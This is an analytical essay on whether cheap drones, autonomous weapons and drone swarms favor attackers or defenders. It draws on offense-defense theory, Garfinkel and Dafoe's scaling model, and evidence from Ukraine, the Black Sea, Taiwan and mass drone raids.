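# Do autonomous weapons and drone swarms favor offense over defense?

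## What does it mean for a weapon to favor offense or defense?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international security studies, describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given objective and a given pair of opponents. Political scientists have used it to explain why some periods saw more wars and arms races than others. Drones and autonomous weapons have revived the subject because strategists disagree about whether cheap drones and weapons that pick their own targets make attack easier or harder. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about the meaning of "offense", which can refer to taking a province, destroying a power station far behind the front, or striking first.

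Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave offense-defense theory its classic form in 1978. He said offense has the advantage when a state finds it easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend its own. Later writers expressed this as a ratio of costs. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones compared what an attacker must invest to win with what the defender has invested, so if it takes $3 million of military capability to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Three years later Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann divided the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On both measures, a higher ratio favors the defender.

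Jervis also asked whether a side gains by attacking first instead of waiting to be attacked. Glaser and Kaufmann argued that this first-strike advantage should have its own name and be left out of the cost ratio. It can be large even when the balance for taking territory favors defense. For example, two countries might each park their bombers on open airfields but have borders protected by mountains and deep fortifications. Neither could conquer the other at a reasonable cost, but whichever air force took off first could destroy the other on the ground.

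Theorists tie the cost ratio mainly to arms races. At 3:1, a state can offset a rival's extra $3 million of attacking forces by spending $1 million. So small an addition gives the rival little cause for alarm, and the buildup dies out. At 1:3, the state must spend $9 million to offset the same forces, and the buildup grows. First-strike advantage bears more directly on crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first. When striking first brings an advantage, each government has to fear that the other will do it, and that fear gives it another reason to strike first.

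Some scholars question whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites two of them. James Fearon suggested that an offensive advantage on land makes the results of war more variable, which might deter cautious leaders. Erik Gartzke suggested that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace could help defenders on the ground.

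A weapon that helps the defender in a battle can also help the attacker in a campaign, so calling it "defensive" can be misleading. Machine guns and barbed wire stopped infantry assaults in the First World War. But after the autumn of 1914, many of the trenches they protected were German ones on French and Belgian soil, so these weapons made it very hard for Britain and France to push the invader out. In October 1973, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles protected its troops from Israeli aircraft as they crossed the Suez Canal and seized the far bank.

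### Cheapness, autonomy and coordination

Arguments about drones often run together three properties that a weapon can have separately.

The first-person-view drone is the standard example of a cheap weapon. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it into a target by remote control. The drone doesn't need to make any decisions itself or communicate with other drones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Accuracy used to be expensive, but he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine* that countries can now manufacture precision weapons and sensors at low cost.

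An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This follows the US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard view, though they note that no definition is broadly accepted. They observe that it includes landmines and missile interceptors, some of which armies have owned for decades. Autonomous weapons can also be expensive. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gave 80,000 Hours the example of the air defenses on American warships. Once the crew switches on their automatic mode, they detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

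A drone swarm consists of many drones that coordinate by adjusting their behavior to one another. Scharre argues that 10,000 drones working together would be very different from 10,000 drones each finding its own target, because the coordinated drones could attack from several directions at once and rearrange themselves as the enemy reacts. An early example is Perdix, a Defense Department project whose drones carried no munitions, as Garfinkel and Dafoe noted in 2019.

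These properties can conflict. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz describes one person overseeing perhaps 50 strike weapons that steer themselves over the last two kilometers. He says a commander might prefer that the weapons not communicate, because an enemy could jam or hack any link between them. They would then provide precise mass with some autonomy, but would not be a swarm. They might not be autonomous weapons in the strict sense either, since a weapon does not select its target if it only homes in on one a person has already picked.

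None of the three properties inherently favors offense or defense. Autonomy in particular can go into almost any weapon, as the essay *Swords and Shields* points out, so its net effect depends on which uses turn out to matter most. For example, a missile that loiters until it finds a radar is built mainly to open the way for an attack, while the warship's automatic mode protects the ship.

### How numbers change the balance

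If drones are going to be cheap, both sides will have many more of them, and it is natural to suppose that the increases cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed why they need not. They start from a function that economists use to study contests. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S how well the attack goes. Then the success an attacker can expect is

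E[S] = F(A, D).

The analyst must decide what S stands for. It might be square miles captured, the value of the captured land, or whether the attack succeeded. A and D can be dollars or some measure of military capability.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the old cost ratio as a special case. They fix a level of success, S\*, find the smallest A that achieves it against a given D, and divide D by that A. They call the result the ratio-for-success. It puts the defender's spending on top, the reverse of the usual order, so a higher number means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. Their version also makes it clear that his formula assumes a constant ratio. Under that assumption, if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million, but the ratio could change as spending rises.

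Their example is a defender who builds a wall along a border. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole wall costs $1 billion, an attacker needs a $100 million force to cross any stretch without a wall, and breaching the wall takes a $2 billion force.

| Share of border walled | Defender spends | Attacker needs | Ratio-for-success (D/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $250 million | $100 million | 2.5 |
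| Half | $500 million | $100 million | 5 |
| Nine tenths | $900 million | $100 million | 9 |
| All | $1 billion | $2 billion | 0.5 |

Completing a half-built wall doubles the defender's cost and multiplies the attacker's by twenty. Until the wall is complete, however, the extra spending achieves nothing because the attacker can go around it. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's therefore rises, which favors the attacker, and then falls sharply when the wall is finished. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growth in the forces first helps the attacker and later the defender. They see a real example in 1940, when Germany attacked France around the end of the Maginot Line, fortifications France had built along part of its eastern border and had not extended, partly because of cost.

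A wall is a special case because only the defender is building. Their model of a ground invasion lets both armies grow. The attacker may strike at any of ten points, and the defender, who cannot tell which, spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses at as few points as possible, but can use at most one unit of force per point before its troops get in each other's way. Only the force in excess of twice the defender's strength at a point gets through. Even if the armies stay equal in size, the amount that gets through rises and then falls as they grow. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends its whole force to one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the figure is back to 0.8, and with five each it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot bring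 more than one unit against it.

*Gap exploitation* causes the rise, because while forces are thin, growth lets the attacker concentrate where the defender happens to be weak. *Defensive saturation* causes the fall, because after a certain point the defender has covered everywhere that matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe add two further conditions for the full pattern. First, a defender who has fully covered a point must be able to hold it. Second, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall, while success at even one point must count for something. The four conditions together are sufficient, though not necessary.

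Missile defense probably does not meet the saturation condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time. On average, two missiles get past if ten arrive, and twenty get past if a hundred arrive. The number that get past rises in proportion to the number fired, so growth on both sides favors the attacker at every scale. To reverse this, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that no path remained open, but they would collide with or destroy one another long before then.

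A large enough defending swarm could, in principle, close the airspace around a target, which the interceptors cannot do. Drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements, and in some designs take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe called it plausible but far from certain that drone swarms would follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern. Their argument assumes that the main defense against a swarm is another swarm, so it applies less if defenders rely mainly on guns or other weapons.

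The prediction therefore depends mainly on two of the three properties, low cost and coordination. Low cost makes large numbers possible, and coordination might let the defender saturate. Without coordination, a large number of cheap defending drones is more like the ship's interceptors, and the second half of the pattern may never occur. Autonomy matters indirectly, because a force that needs a pilot for every drone runs out of pilots. All of this is theory that has not been tested against combat between swarms. The ground model also assumes that the defender cannot see the attack coming, which is a strong assumption for battlefields that drones watch constantly. Even if the shape of the curve is right, a general cannot use the model to determine which side of the peak he is on.

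### Objections to the concept

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies land warfare, has long argued that how armies use their forces matters more than the technology they hold. His book *Military Power* examines two battles that illustrate this. In March 1918, German infantry with hardly any tanks broke through the British front, despite the machine guns and wire that had stopped earlier attacks, because they had learned to advance in small groups behind a short, carefully planned bombardment. In July 1944, British armored divisions near Caen failed to get through a deep German defense, despite having far more tanks and aircraft. Anyone judging by equipment would have guessed both results wrong. Scharre made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that finding the best way to use a technology counts most in a military revolution, more than having it first.

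A defender of the theory can reply that tactics belong inside the function F, and that for any given tactics a new weapon may still make attack cheaper or more expensive. This is fair, but it means the balance can't be determined from the weapon's specifications alone. It also makes forecasting harder, since armies discover tactics by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe concede that attempts to forecast the balance have often failed, and note that before 1914 most analysts missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted it toward defense. They think changes in quantity are easier to foresee than changes in kind. A 1991 study led by Biddle himself gives them some support. Using a model with several dozen parameters, it also found that as forces on both sides grow, they help the attacker at first and the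 defender later.

Scharre goes further, contending in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (October 2025) that the offense-defense balance is not a well-defined concept. The scaling model illustrates the problem, because an analyst can't calculate F without first choosing what counts as success, whether to count dollars or capabilities, how large the forces are, and whose they are. Two analysts who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same drone even if they agree on the facts. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, raises a different objection, that the debate over offense and defense misses the real shift cheap drones are causing in how armies fight.

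These criticisms seriously weaken the general question of whether drones favor offense. They apply much less to a narrower question, such as whether a particular army, with its present tactics, can take a town from a particular opponent more easily now that both have drones. That question has an answer, but it may not hold for another objective, so the balance has to be worked out separately for each. A writer in Small Wars Journal argues that drones are effective tactically but cannot control terrain. If so, a weapon that makes it much easier to destroy a refinery may do little for an army that wants to occupy the city beside it, and neither result shows whether a government in a crisis would gain by shooting first.

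## Do drones make it easier to seize territory or to hold it?

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region Armenians had held since the 1990s, and won back most of the land it had lost there. Its Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli-made loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving into a target, destroyed much of the Armenian armor, artillery and air defense. Azerbaijan published footage of the strikes throughout the war, and many viewers concluded that drones favor attackers.

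Antonio Calcara and colleagues replied in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that Armenia had mostly old Soviet air defenses, poorly suited to finding small, slow aircraft. A better-equipped opponent could have shot down many of the drones. Azerbaijan still needed infantry, who took the key town of Shusha in close fighting. The war is therefore better evidence about one badly matched pair of armies than about drones in general. It also provides little evidence about very cheap weapons or swarms, since a TB2 costs millions of dollars and a crew flies it from the ground.

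Jack Watling, a British land-warfare researcher, drew a different lesson from the same war. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* quotes him as saying that the difficulty is getting a force to its objective in fighting condition and then keeping it there while the enemy can find and strike it. That difficulty affects defenders as well as attackers.

### The case for the defender

T.X. Hammes argues in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that Azerbaijan's victory was an exception, possible because Azerbaijan had modern weapons and ideas while its opponent had those of the last century. He expects the defender to gain when both states are well equipped.

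His argument starts with surveillance, which satellites, drones and electronic sensors are making almost constant. Any unit that moves reveals its position, and precise weapons can then hit it from much farther away than before. Because scattered launchers can all fire at the same spot, an army no longer has to gather its troops to concentrate its firepower, and gathering them has become dangerous.

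Both sides face this, but a defender can stay in place, dig in, watch through sensors that emit no signal, and remain hidden until he fires. An attacker has to move to take ground, often through a bottleneck. Hammes thought a defender might reasonably launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions against each attack by a brigade (a few thousand soldiers).

Hammes also distinguishes a lasting advantage for offense from the temporary one an attacker gets by choosing when and where to strike. Surprise can bring success in the opening days, but if the attack runs out of strength before it reaches its goal, the attacker must fight the long war he meant to avoid.

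Hammes wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and expected autonomous weapons to do much of the fighting. The war has tested his reasoning, but mostly with cheap drones flown by people.

### Why assaults fail in Ukraine

Soldiers call the strip on both sides of the front the kill zone. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the war daily, put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (May 2026). The institute found that neither army had been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front in the numbers a breakthrough requires.

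A column that drives at 30 kilometers an hour needs 40 minutes to cross 20 kilometers, and surveillance drones can watch it the whole way. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* estimates that one operator, flying one drone at a time, can attack an approaching American tank six times before the tank gets close enough to fire back, so an early miss still leaves time for more attacks.

A formula from the First World War shows why such losses can ruin an attack even when many soldiers survive the crossing. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled two forces that can all shoot at each other, and found that

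fighting strength = e × N²,

where N is the number of soldiers and e is how effective each one is. If 300 attackers reach 100 equally good defenders, their three-to-one advantage in numbers becomes nine to one in strength. If drones stop 200 of them on the way, 100 meet 100 and the advantage is gone. Those who do take the position then need food, ammunition and evacuation, all of which must cross the same zone.

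It affects defenders too. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (2026), Édouard Maurin, who fought with a volunteer platoon near Pokrovsk, describes two neighboring Ukrainian positions in January 2025. One was an open trench, 80 meters long, whose location the Russians already knew. The platoon's first eight men there were out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six riflemen in two holes hidden under trees held out for ten days against the same assault, with a drone bringing them water and ammunition. The defender Hammes describes does well when he hides, but a conventional fortification may only show the enemy where to strike.

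Drones now cause most of the losses in the war in Ukraine. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, attributes to them about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (June 2026), by Horowitz and two co-authors for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts their share at 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the kill zone. Neither source separates attackers' casualties from defenders', so the figures don't show which side drones help. The share also depends on what other weapons are available, and Molloy notes that Ukraine relied on drones partly because it was short of artillery shells.

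The movement of the front is better evidence. By the Institute for the Study of War's count, Russia gained 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025, or roughly 4,800 square kilometers over the year, which is 0.8 percent of Ukraine. In 2026 the advance nearly stopped. Figures for October come from the institute's assessment, republished in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*. Those for November come from the news agency AFP's analysis of the institute's data, reported by the Slovak broadcaster ta3 in *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026).

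| Period | Net Russian gain, square kilometers per day |
|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 13.2 |
| January to April 2025 | 9.76 |
| January to April 2026 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | −0.88 |
| November 2026 | under 0.7 |

*Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russian troops seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometers that month and lost nearly as much elsewhere. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded in November. If that is right, Russia suffered about 350 casualties for each square kilometer it took, without subtracting the territory it lost. However, the count comes from Russia's enemy and includes men hit while defending.

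### How attackers have still gained ground

Since 2025, Russia has responded to the kill zone mainly by sending in very few men at a time. Groups of one to three infantrymen slip past Ukrainian strongpoints, meet behind them, and attack once about a squad has gathered. This works because the defenders have had to spread out too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, thin defenses likewise leave gaps. As a result, the Institute for the Study of War's maps show the two armies' positions mixed together, with no continuous front line.

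Russia also used drones to keep supplies from reaching defenders. Around Pokrovsk, the specialist drone unit Rubikon struck vehicles on the roads into the city while infantry worked their way forward. The city fell, but the campaign took 22 months. *Panic in the rear*, a May 2026 analysis by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, found that Russian forces advanced up to 15 kilometers there and then stalled for nearly five months.

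Ukraine's gains in early 2026 are harder to reconcile with defensive dominance. In February its forces retook about 200 square kilometers (78 square miles) in five days. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the last two weeks of that month were the first since the summer of 2023 in which Ukraine retook more land than it lost. In March Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind positions where observers had previously seen Russian troops, in a zone that had been closed to vehicles a year earlier. In April Russia lost a net 116 square kilometers.

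Strikes on Russian supply lines helped prepare these attacks. Horowitz and his co-authors describe Ukrainian drones reaching targets 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, where Russian trucks and depots had been fairly safe. One of these drones, the American-supplied Hornet, costs under $10,000 to produce and has limited autonomy. According to Meduza, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred meters. By late May, Ukraine was also hitting traffic more than 160 kilometers back, on the highway that connects Russia with Crimea, and occupation officials had restricted civilian trucks there.

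Cutting supplies can help either an attack or a defense. It wore down the Ukrainian garrison at Pokrovsk, and a year later it weakened both Russian assault units and the Russian troops holding ground that Ukraine wanted back. The outcome may depend most on which side has the better drone force in a given sector, much as control of the air has long helped attackers and defenders alike. Ukraine spent months gaining that advantage, hunting Rubikon's operators from August 2025 and striking Russian radars and air defenses through the winter.

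Some Ukrainian units now build their assaults around drones. The notes to *Drone Assault and the Future of Maneuver in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Nastenko and Kofman, 2026) describe a regiment that pairs a small infantry force with a large drone component. *Új ukrán taktika próbálja visszahozni a mozgó hadviselést a drónháborúba* (Tari, 2026) reports that the army is combining armor with air and ground drones, jamming and robotic supply. According to Tari, the method seems to work locally, but nobody yet knows whether it can break the deadlock on a larger scale. Meduza is skeptical, and found that two earlier Ukrainian attacks of this general kind had each gained about 10 kilometers before Russian reserves arrived.

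### The front in autumn 2026

By November neither army was taking much ground. According to AFP's figures, Russia had gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometers a month since May. But the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team that maps the war, found that Russian-held territory shrank by 88 square kilometers in November and by 257 over three months (Kostenko, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). Mapmakers have to decide who controls areas where both sides have a few soldiers, and when changes are this small, those decisions can determine whether Russia appears to have gained or lost land.

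Jomini of the West judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength, but records no Ukrainian gains in the last week of November (*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, 2026). Psaropoulos reports that Ukraine has become better at intercepting small groups of Russian infiltrators, so infiltration may also be losing its value (*Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km*, 2026). Russia still had the initiative around Dobropillya at the start of November. The Ukrainian corps defending that area had warned in May that Russian forces there had the advantage in both drones and infantry.

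It is hard to say how much of the deadlock drones explain. In the summer of 2023, when small attack drones were still far less common, minefields and artillery stopped a large Ukrainian offensive. Molloy estimates that Ukraine's drone use rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, yet Russia took hundreds of square kilometers a month in both years. If having more drones were enough for a defender to stop an attacker, Russia should have advanced more slowly in 2025.

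Several other things changed before the Russian advance collapsed in 2026. SpaceX cut off Russian users of its satellite internet service, Starlink, which Russian drone units had relied on. Ukraine reorganized its army into corps and improved its planning. Ukrainian and Western officials also say that Russia has been losing soldiers faster than it recruits them since December 2025, although Meduza could not confirm this from its own casualty research. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the collapse to a combination of causes, and the evidence supports this. Drones inflict heavy losses on massed assaults by either army, while manpower, planning and communications largely determine which army can still advance by other means.

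### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russian warships closed its ports in 2022. Missiles fired from the shore sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* that April. In October Ukraine began attacking the Russian fleet's base at Sevastopol with drone boats, small craft packed with explosives that pilots steer by satellite link. Groups of drone boats sank the missile ship *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in February 2024. Cruise missiles hit other vessels in dock. Russia moved most of its larger ships east to Novorossiysk, and merchant ships returned to Ukraine's ports.

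Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed a model that helps explain how cheap boats could do this. In simplified form,

ships lost = (weapons fired accurately − weapons stopped) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship.

Suppose four ships can each stop three attackers, and two hits sink a ship. Together they can stop twelve attackers. If twenty attack, eight hit, which is enough to sink all four ships if the hits are spread evenly. This is a saturation attack, which uses more weapons than the defense can engage at once. Low prices make the extra eight affordable. In 2021, Hammes applied Hughes's work to coasts. He argued that forces on land can fire more missiles for less money than a fleet can, and can hide among buildings and hills while ships are in the open.

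Ukraine's drone boats went on the offensive, attacking Russian warships and sometimes hitting them in their own harbors. They achieved what naval strategists call sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using a stretch of water without being able to control it oneself. Russia could no longer safely blockade Odesa or threaten a landing there, but Ukraine still could not put an army ashore in Crimea. The campaign therefore made it easier to defend a coast against an invasion from the sea.

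Denying an enemy the use of an area can also be a form of attack. According to *Ukraine Update* (Hill 2026), Ukrainian drones halted shipping through the Sea of Azov in July 2026. In November, after weeks of strikes on nearby air defenses, drones and missiles brought down a span of the road bridge between Russia and Crimea, and the wreckage blocked the shipping channel below. These attacks damage Russia's trade and would make it harder for Russia to supply Crimea if Ukraine tried to retake it.

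### Taiwan

Russian infantry can cross a watched field in twos and threes, but a Chinese army invading Taiwan would have to board ships, cross at least 130 kilometers of open water and land on one of a few suitable beaches. It would be massed, moving and visible, which Hammes considers the worst situation for an attacker.

American planners have tried to use drones to help defend Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, told *The Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", where large numbers of drones in the air and water would delay an invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. The Pentagon's Replicator program, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in 2023, was supposed to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but press reports put the number delivered by then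 in the hundreds. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Distance is a large part of the difficulty of defending Taiwan with drones. Most of the small drones that dominate the Ukrainian front could reach landing craft near the beach if launched from the island, but they could not get there from American bases. Guam is about 2,700 kilometers away. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a mix of cheap short-range drones and more expensive long-range ones, stocked in place before a war starts. Ukraine has received weapons and parts across its land borders throughout the war, but Taiwan would have to fight with what was already on the island or what could get through a blockade.

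Hammes's argument also works against the United States here. He expects shore-based weapons to dominate the nearby sea and offense to regain its advantage farther out. American ships coming to Taiwan's aid would sail toward the Chinese coast, where China has land-based missiles and places to hide them. China might also blockade the island instead of landing, in which case its opponents would have to cross dangerous water.

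Chinese strategists write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which artificial intelligence runs through sensors, command and weapons. China's 2019 defense white paper described it as on the horizon. Elsa Kania's 2017 CNAS study, *Battlefield Singularity*, found Chinese officers interested in using swarms to overwhelm expensive targets such as aircraft carriers. In an invasion, swarms could go in ahead of the ships to use up Taiwan's interceptors and hunt for its hidden launchers. If that worked, Taiwan could no longer stay in place and wait for the invasion force. Such an attack would depend on coordination among many drones, and the war in Ukraine offers much less evidence about that than about the effects of cheap drones.

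Cogan and Panda conclude in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense by raising an invader's losses and making its forces harder to supply. They say this depends on affordable purchases, secure production, new doctrine and an answer to Chinese countermeasures, and they expect the balance in the strait to keep shifting. Production may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Taiwan's government aims for about 180,000 drones a year by 2028, fewer than Ukraine used in an average month of 2025. China dominates the world market for commercial drones and makes many of the parts that other countries need for theirs. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 percent still did in 2025. In a war over Taiwan, China could stop supplying its opponents while continuing to supply its own forces.

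## Can defenders stop mass drone attacks far from the front?

An attacker sending drones far behind the front can choose among hundreds of refineries, substations and airfields, so the defender must either protect them all or decide which to leave exposed. A ground attack is usually easier to anticipate, and it requires an army to take territory, whereas a drone sent against a power station only has to reach it.

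A saturation attack makes the defender's position worse because once the interceptors run out, every additional drone gets through. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city has 60 interceptors that each hit 90 percent of the time. Against 100 drones they stop 54, and 46 get through. Against 200 drones they still stop 54, and 146 get through, so doubling the attack more than triples the number that arrive. To keep that number at 46, the city would need about 171 interceptors. If the attacker could choose any one of five cities, each would need 171, for a total of 855, and most of them would be in cities that weren't attacked.

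In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a warship always has an interceptor for each missile, so its losses grow only in proportion to the size of the attack. If a defender runs out of interceptors, its losses grow more than proportionally.

### Russia's drones over Ukraine

Most of the evidence about mass attacks comes from Russia's Shahed-type drones, slow propeller-driven aircraft of Iranian design that are cheap for their range. They usually fly to coordinates that a crew entered before launch, so a person has selected the target. They also mostly fly separately, though *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia as improving their coordination.

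In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, the data analyst Marcus Welsch counted 7,503 long-range drones launched by Russia in May 2026, the most in any month of the war until then. Ukraine stopped 91.5 percent of them. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the number of drones that got through fell from 1,077 to 634, and the number of places hit fell from 979 to 458.

Large raids did no better than small ones. On May 13 and 14, Russia launched 1,567 drones, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 94 percent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). In the invented example, the share stopped drops from 54 percent to 27 percent when the attack doubles. The absence of a similar drop here suggests that Ukraine wasn't running out of ways to engage drones.

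These rates come from Ukraine's own air force, and they include decoys. Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which co-publishes Welsch's monitor, reports that decoys made up 38 percent of the drones Russia sent in December 2025. Shooting down a decoy uses up an interceptor without protecting anything on the ground.

By May, Ukraine handled cheap drones better than any other part of Russia's attacks, but it stopped only 26 percent of the 92 ballistic missiles Russia fired that month. Each missile carries a warhead of roughly 400 to 500 kilograms, several times what a drone carries. Although fewer drones got through than in April, the weight of explosives that got through rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia used more missiles. The United Nations recorded at least 274 civilians killed and 1,763 injured in May.

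### Operation Spiderweb and the refinery campaign

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers at airbases as far away as Siberia. It smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near the bases, so they didn't have to cross the defended airspace in between. Ukraine said it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, but independent counts were much lower.

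| Who counted | Aircraft lost or damaged |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| US officials | About 20 hit, of which 10 or 11 destroyed |
| Janes | 12 destroyed, 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| Open-source analysts | Estimates from 12 to 23 damaged or destroyed |

bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) gives the American estimate, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects the open-source estimates. The SBU also claimed about $7 billion in damage, which The Kyiv Independent could not verify.

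Even by the lowest count, 117 small drones did remarkable damage. But buying them was only a small part of the operation, which took 18 months to plan and depended on Russia not expecting it. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defense-intelligence company Janes, concludes that pilots probably steered the drones onto their targets over mobile phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and finished the mission using artificial intelligence. Spiderweb is therefore mainly evidence about cheap drones and surprise, since autonomy served only as a limited backup. Because some of the bombers belong to Russia's nuclear forces, the raid also matters beyond the war in Ukraine.

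Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil has relied on repeated drone attacks. The drones fly hundreds of kilometers, and Russia has far more territory to protect than Ukraine does. Ukraine has also been wearing down Russia's defenses. A researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had attacked nearly 80 Russian air-defense and electronic-warfare systems in March and April 2026. He warned of a cascading failure, in which each lost system makes the next raid easier.

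Ukraine resumed regular attacks on refineries in late October, after an energy ceasefire collapsed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026). Within three weeks it had disrupted or halted 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries. Meduza also cites industry sources who told Reuters that refining had fallen from more than 700,000 tonnes of oil a day to about 400,000.

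Drivers soon faced shortages. Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026) puts output that month at 2.5 million tonnes, compared with normal demand of up to 3.1 million. Russia imported about half a million tonnes of fuel, nearly enough in total to cover the gap, but the share of filling stations with gasoline still fell from 90 percent on November 10 to 49 percent on November 29, according to an app that collects customers' reports.

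It is less clear whether such damage changes the outcome of a war. Strikes in spring 2026 cut Russia's oil production, but its oil revenue rose because the war in Iran had pushed up prices. Russia's much longer campaign has not broken Ukraine's energy supply or arms production. Welsch attributes this partly to Ukraine scattering its factories early.

Strikes deep inside enemy territory can also substitute for air defense. In *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases*, Katola (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War thinks Ukraine attacks Russian industry and bomber bases partly to make up for its shortage of interceptors. If Ukraine can't shoot down enough missiles and glide bombs, it can try to destroy the planes that carry them and the plants that supply them.

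### Iran, the Houthis and the cost of interception

Israel has stopped a larger share of drones than Ukraine has. In one night in April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel said that it and its partners stopped 99 percent of them, including every drone. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. Israel reported stopping 86 percent of the missiles it tried to intercept and more than 99 percent of the drones. The drones had to fly for hours over territory where Israeli and allied aircraft were waiting, while Ukraine gets much less warning.

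The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. By January 2025 the US Navy had fired nearly 400 munitions at Houthi drones and missiles. About 200 of these were large air-defense missiles costing roughly $2 million to $4 million each. The Houthis hit no American warship in that time, but they made the route so risky for merchant ships that shipping companies sent much of their traffic around Africa.

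American bases fared worse after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *How Did Iran Hit 20 US Bases and Destroy Dozens of Jets?* reports that Iranian strikes hit at least 20 US military sites in eight countries and damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment. The Kyiv Independent puts the damage from Shahed drones alone at more than a billion dollars. American forces may have deliberately allowed some of these hits. Mark Cancian, a military analyst cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pointed out that they can let some incoming weapons land to save interceptors.

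That choice makes sense because interceptors are often much more expensive than drones. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. In *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment describes defenders firing missiles worth $500,000 to $1 million at drones worth $20,000 to $30,000. That puts the ratio between about 17 and 50, which he says no defender can sustain.

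The usual reply is that an interceptor's price should be set against the damage it prevents. On that view, firing is worthwhile when

chance of a hit × damage prevented > price of the interceptor.

If a $1 million missile has a 90 percent chance of stopping a drone that would do $5 million of damage, firing it prevents $4.5 million of damage on average, which is more than the missile costs. This is true even if the drone cost only $30,000. Protecting a warship with 300 people aboard would justify a much more expensive missile.

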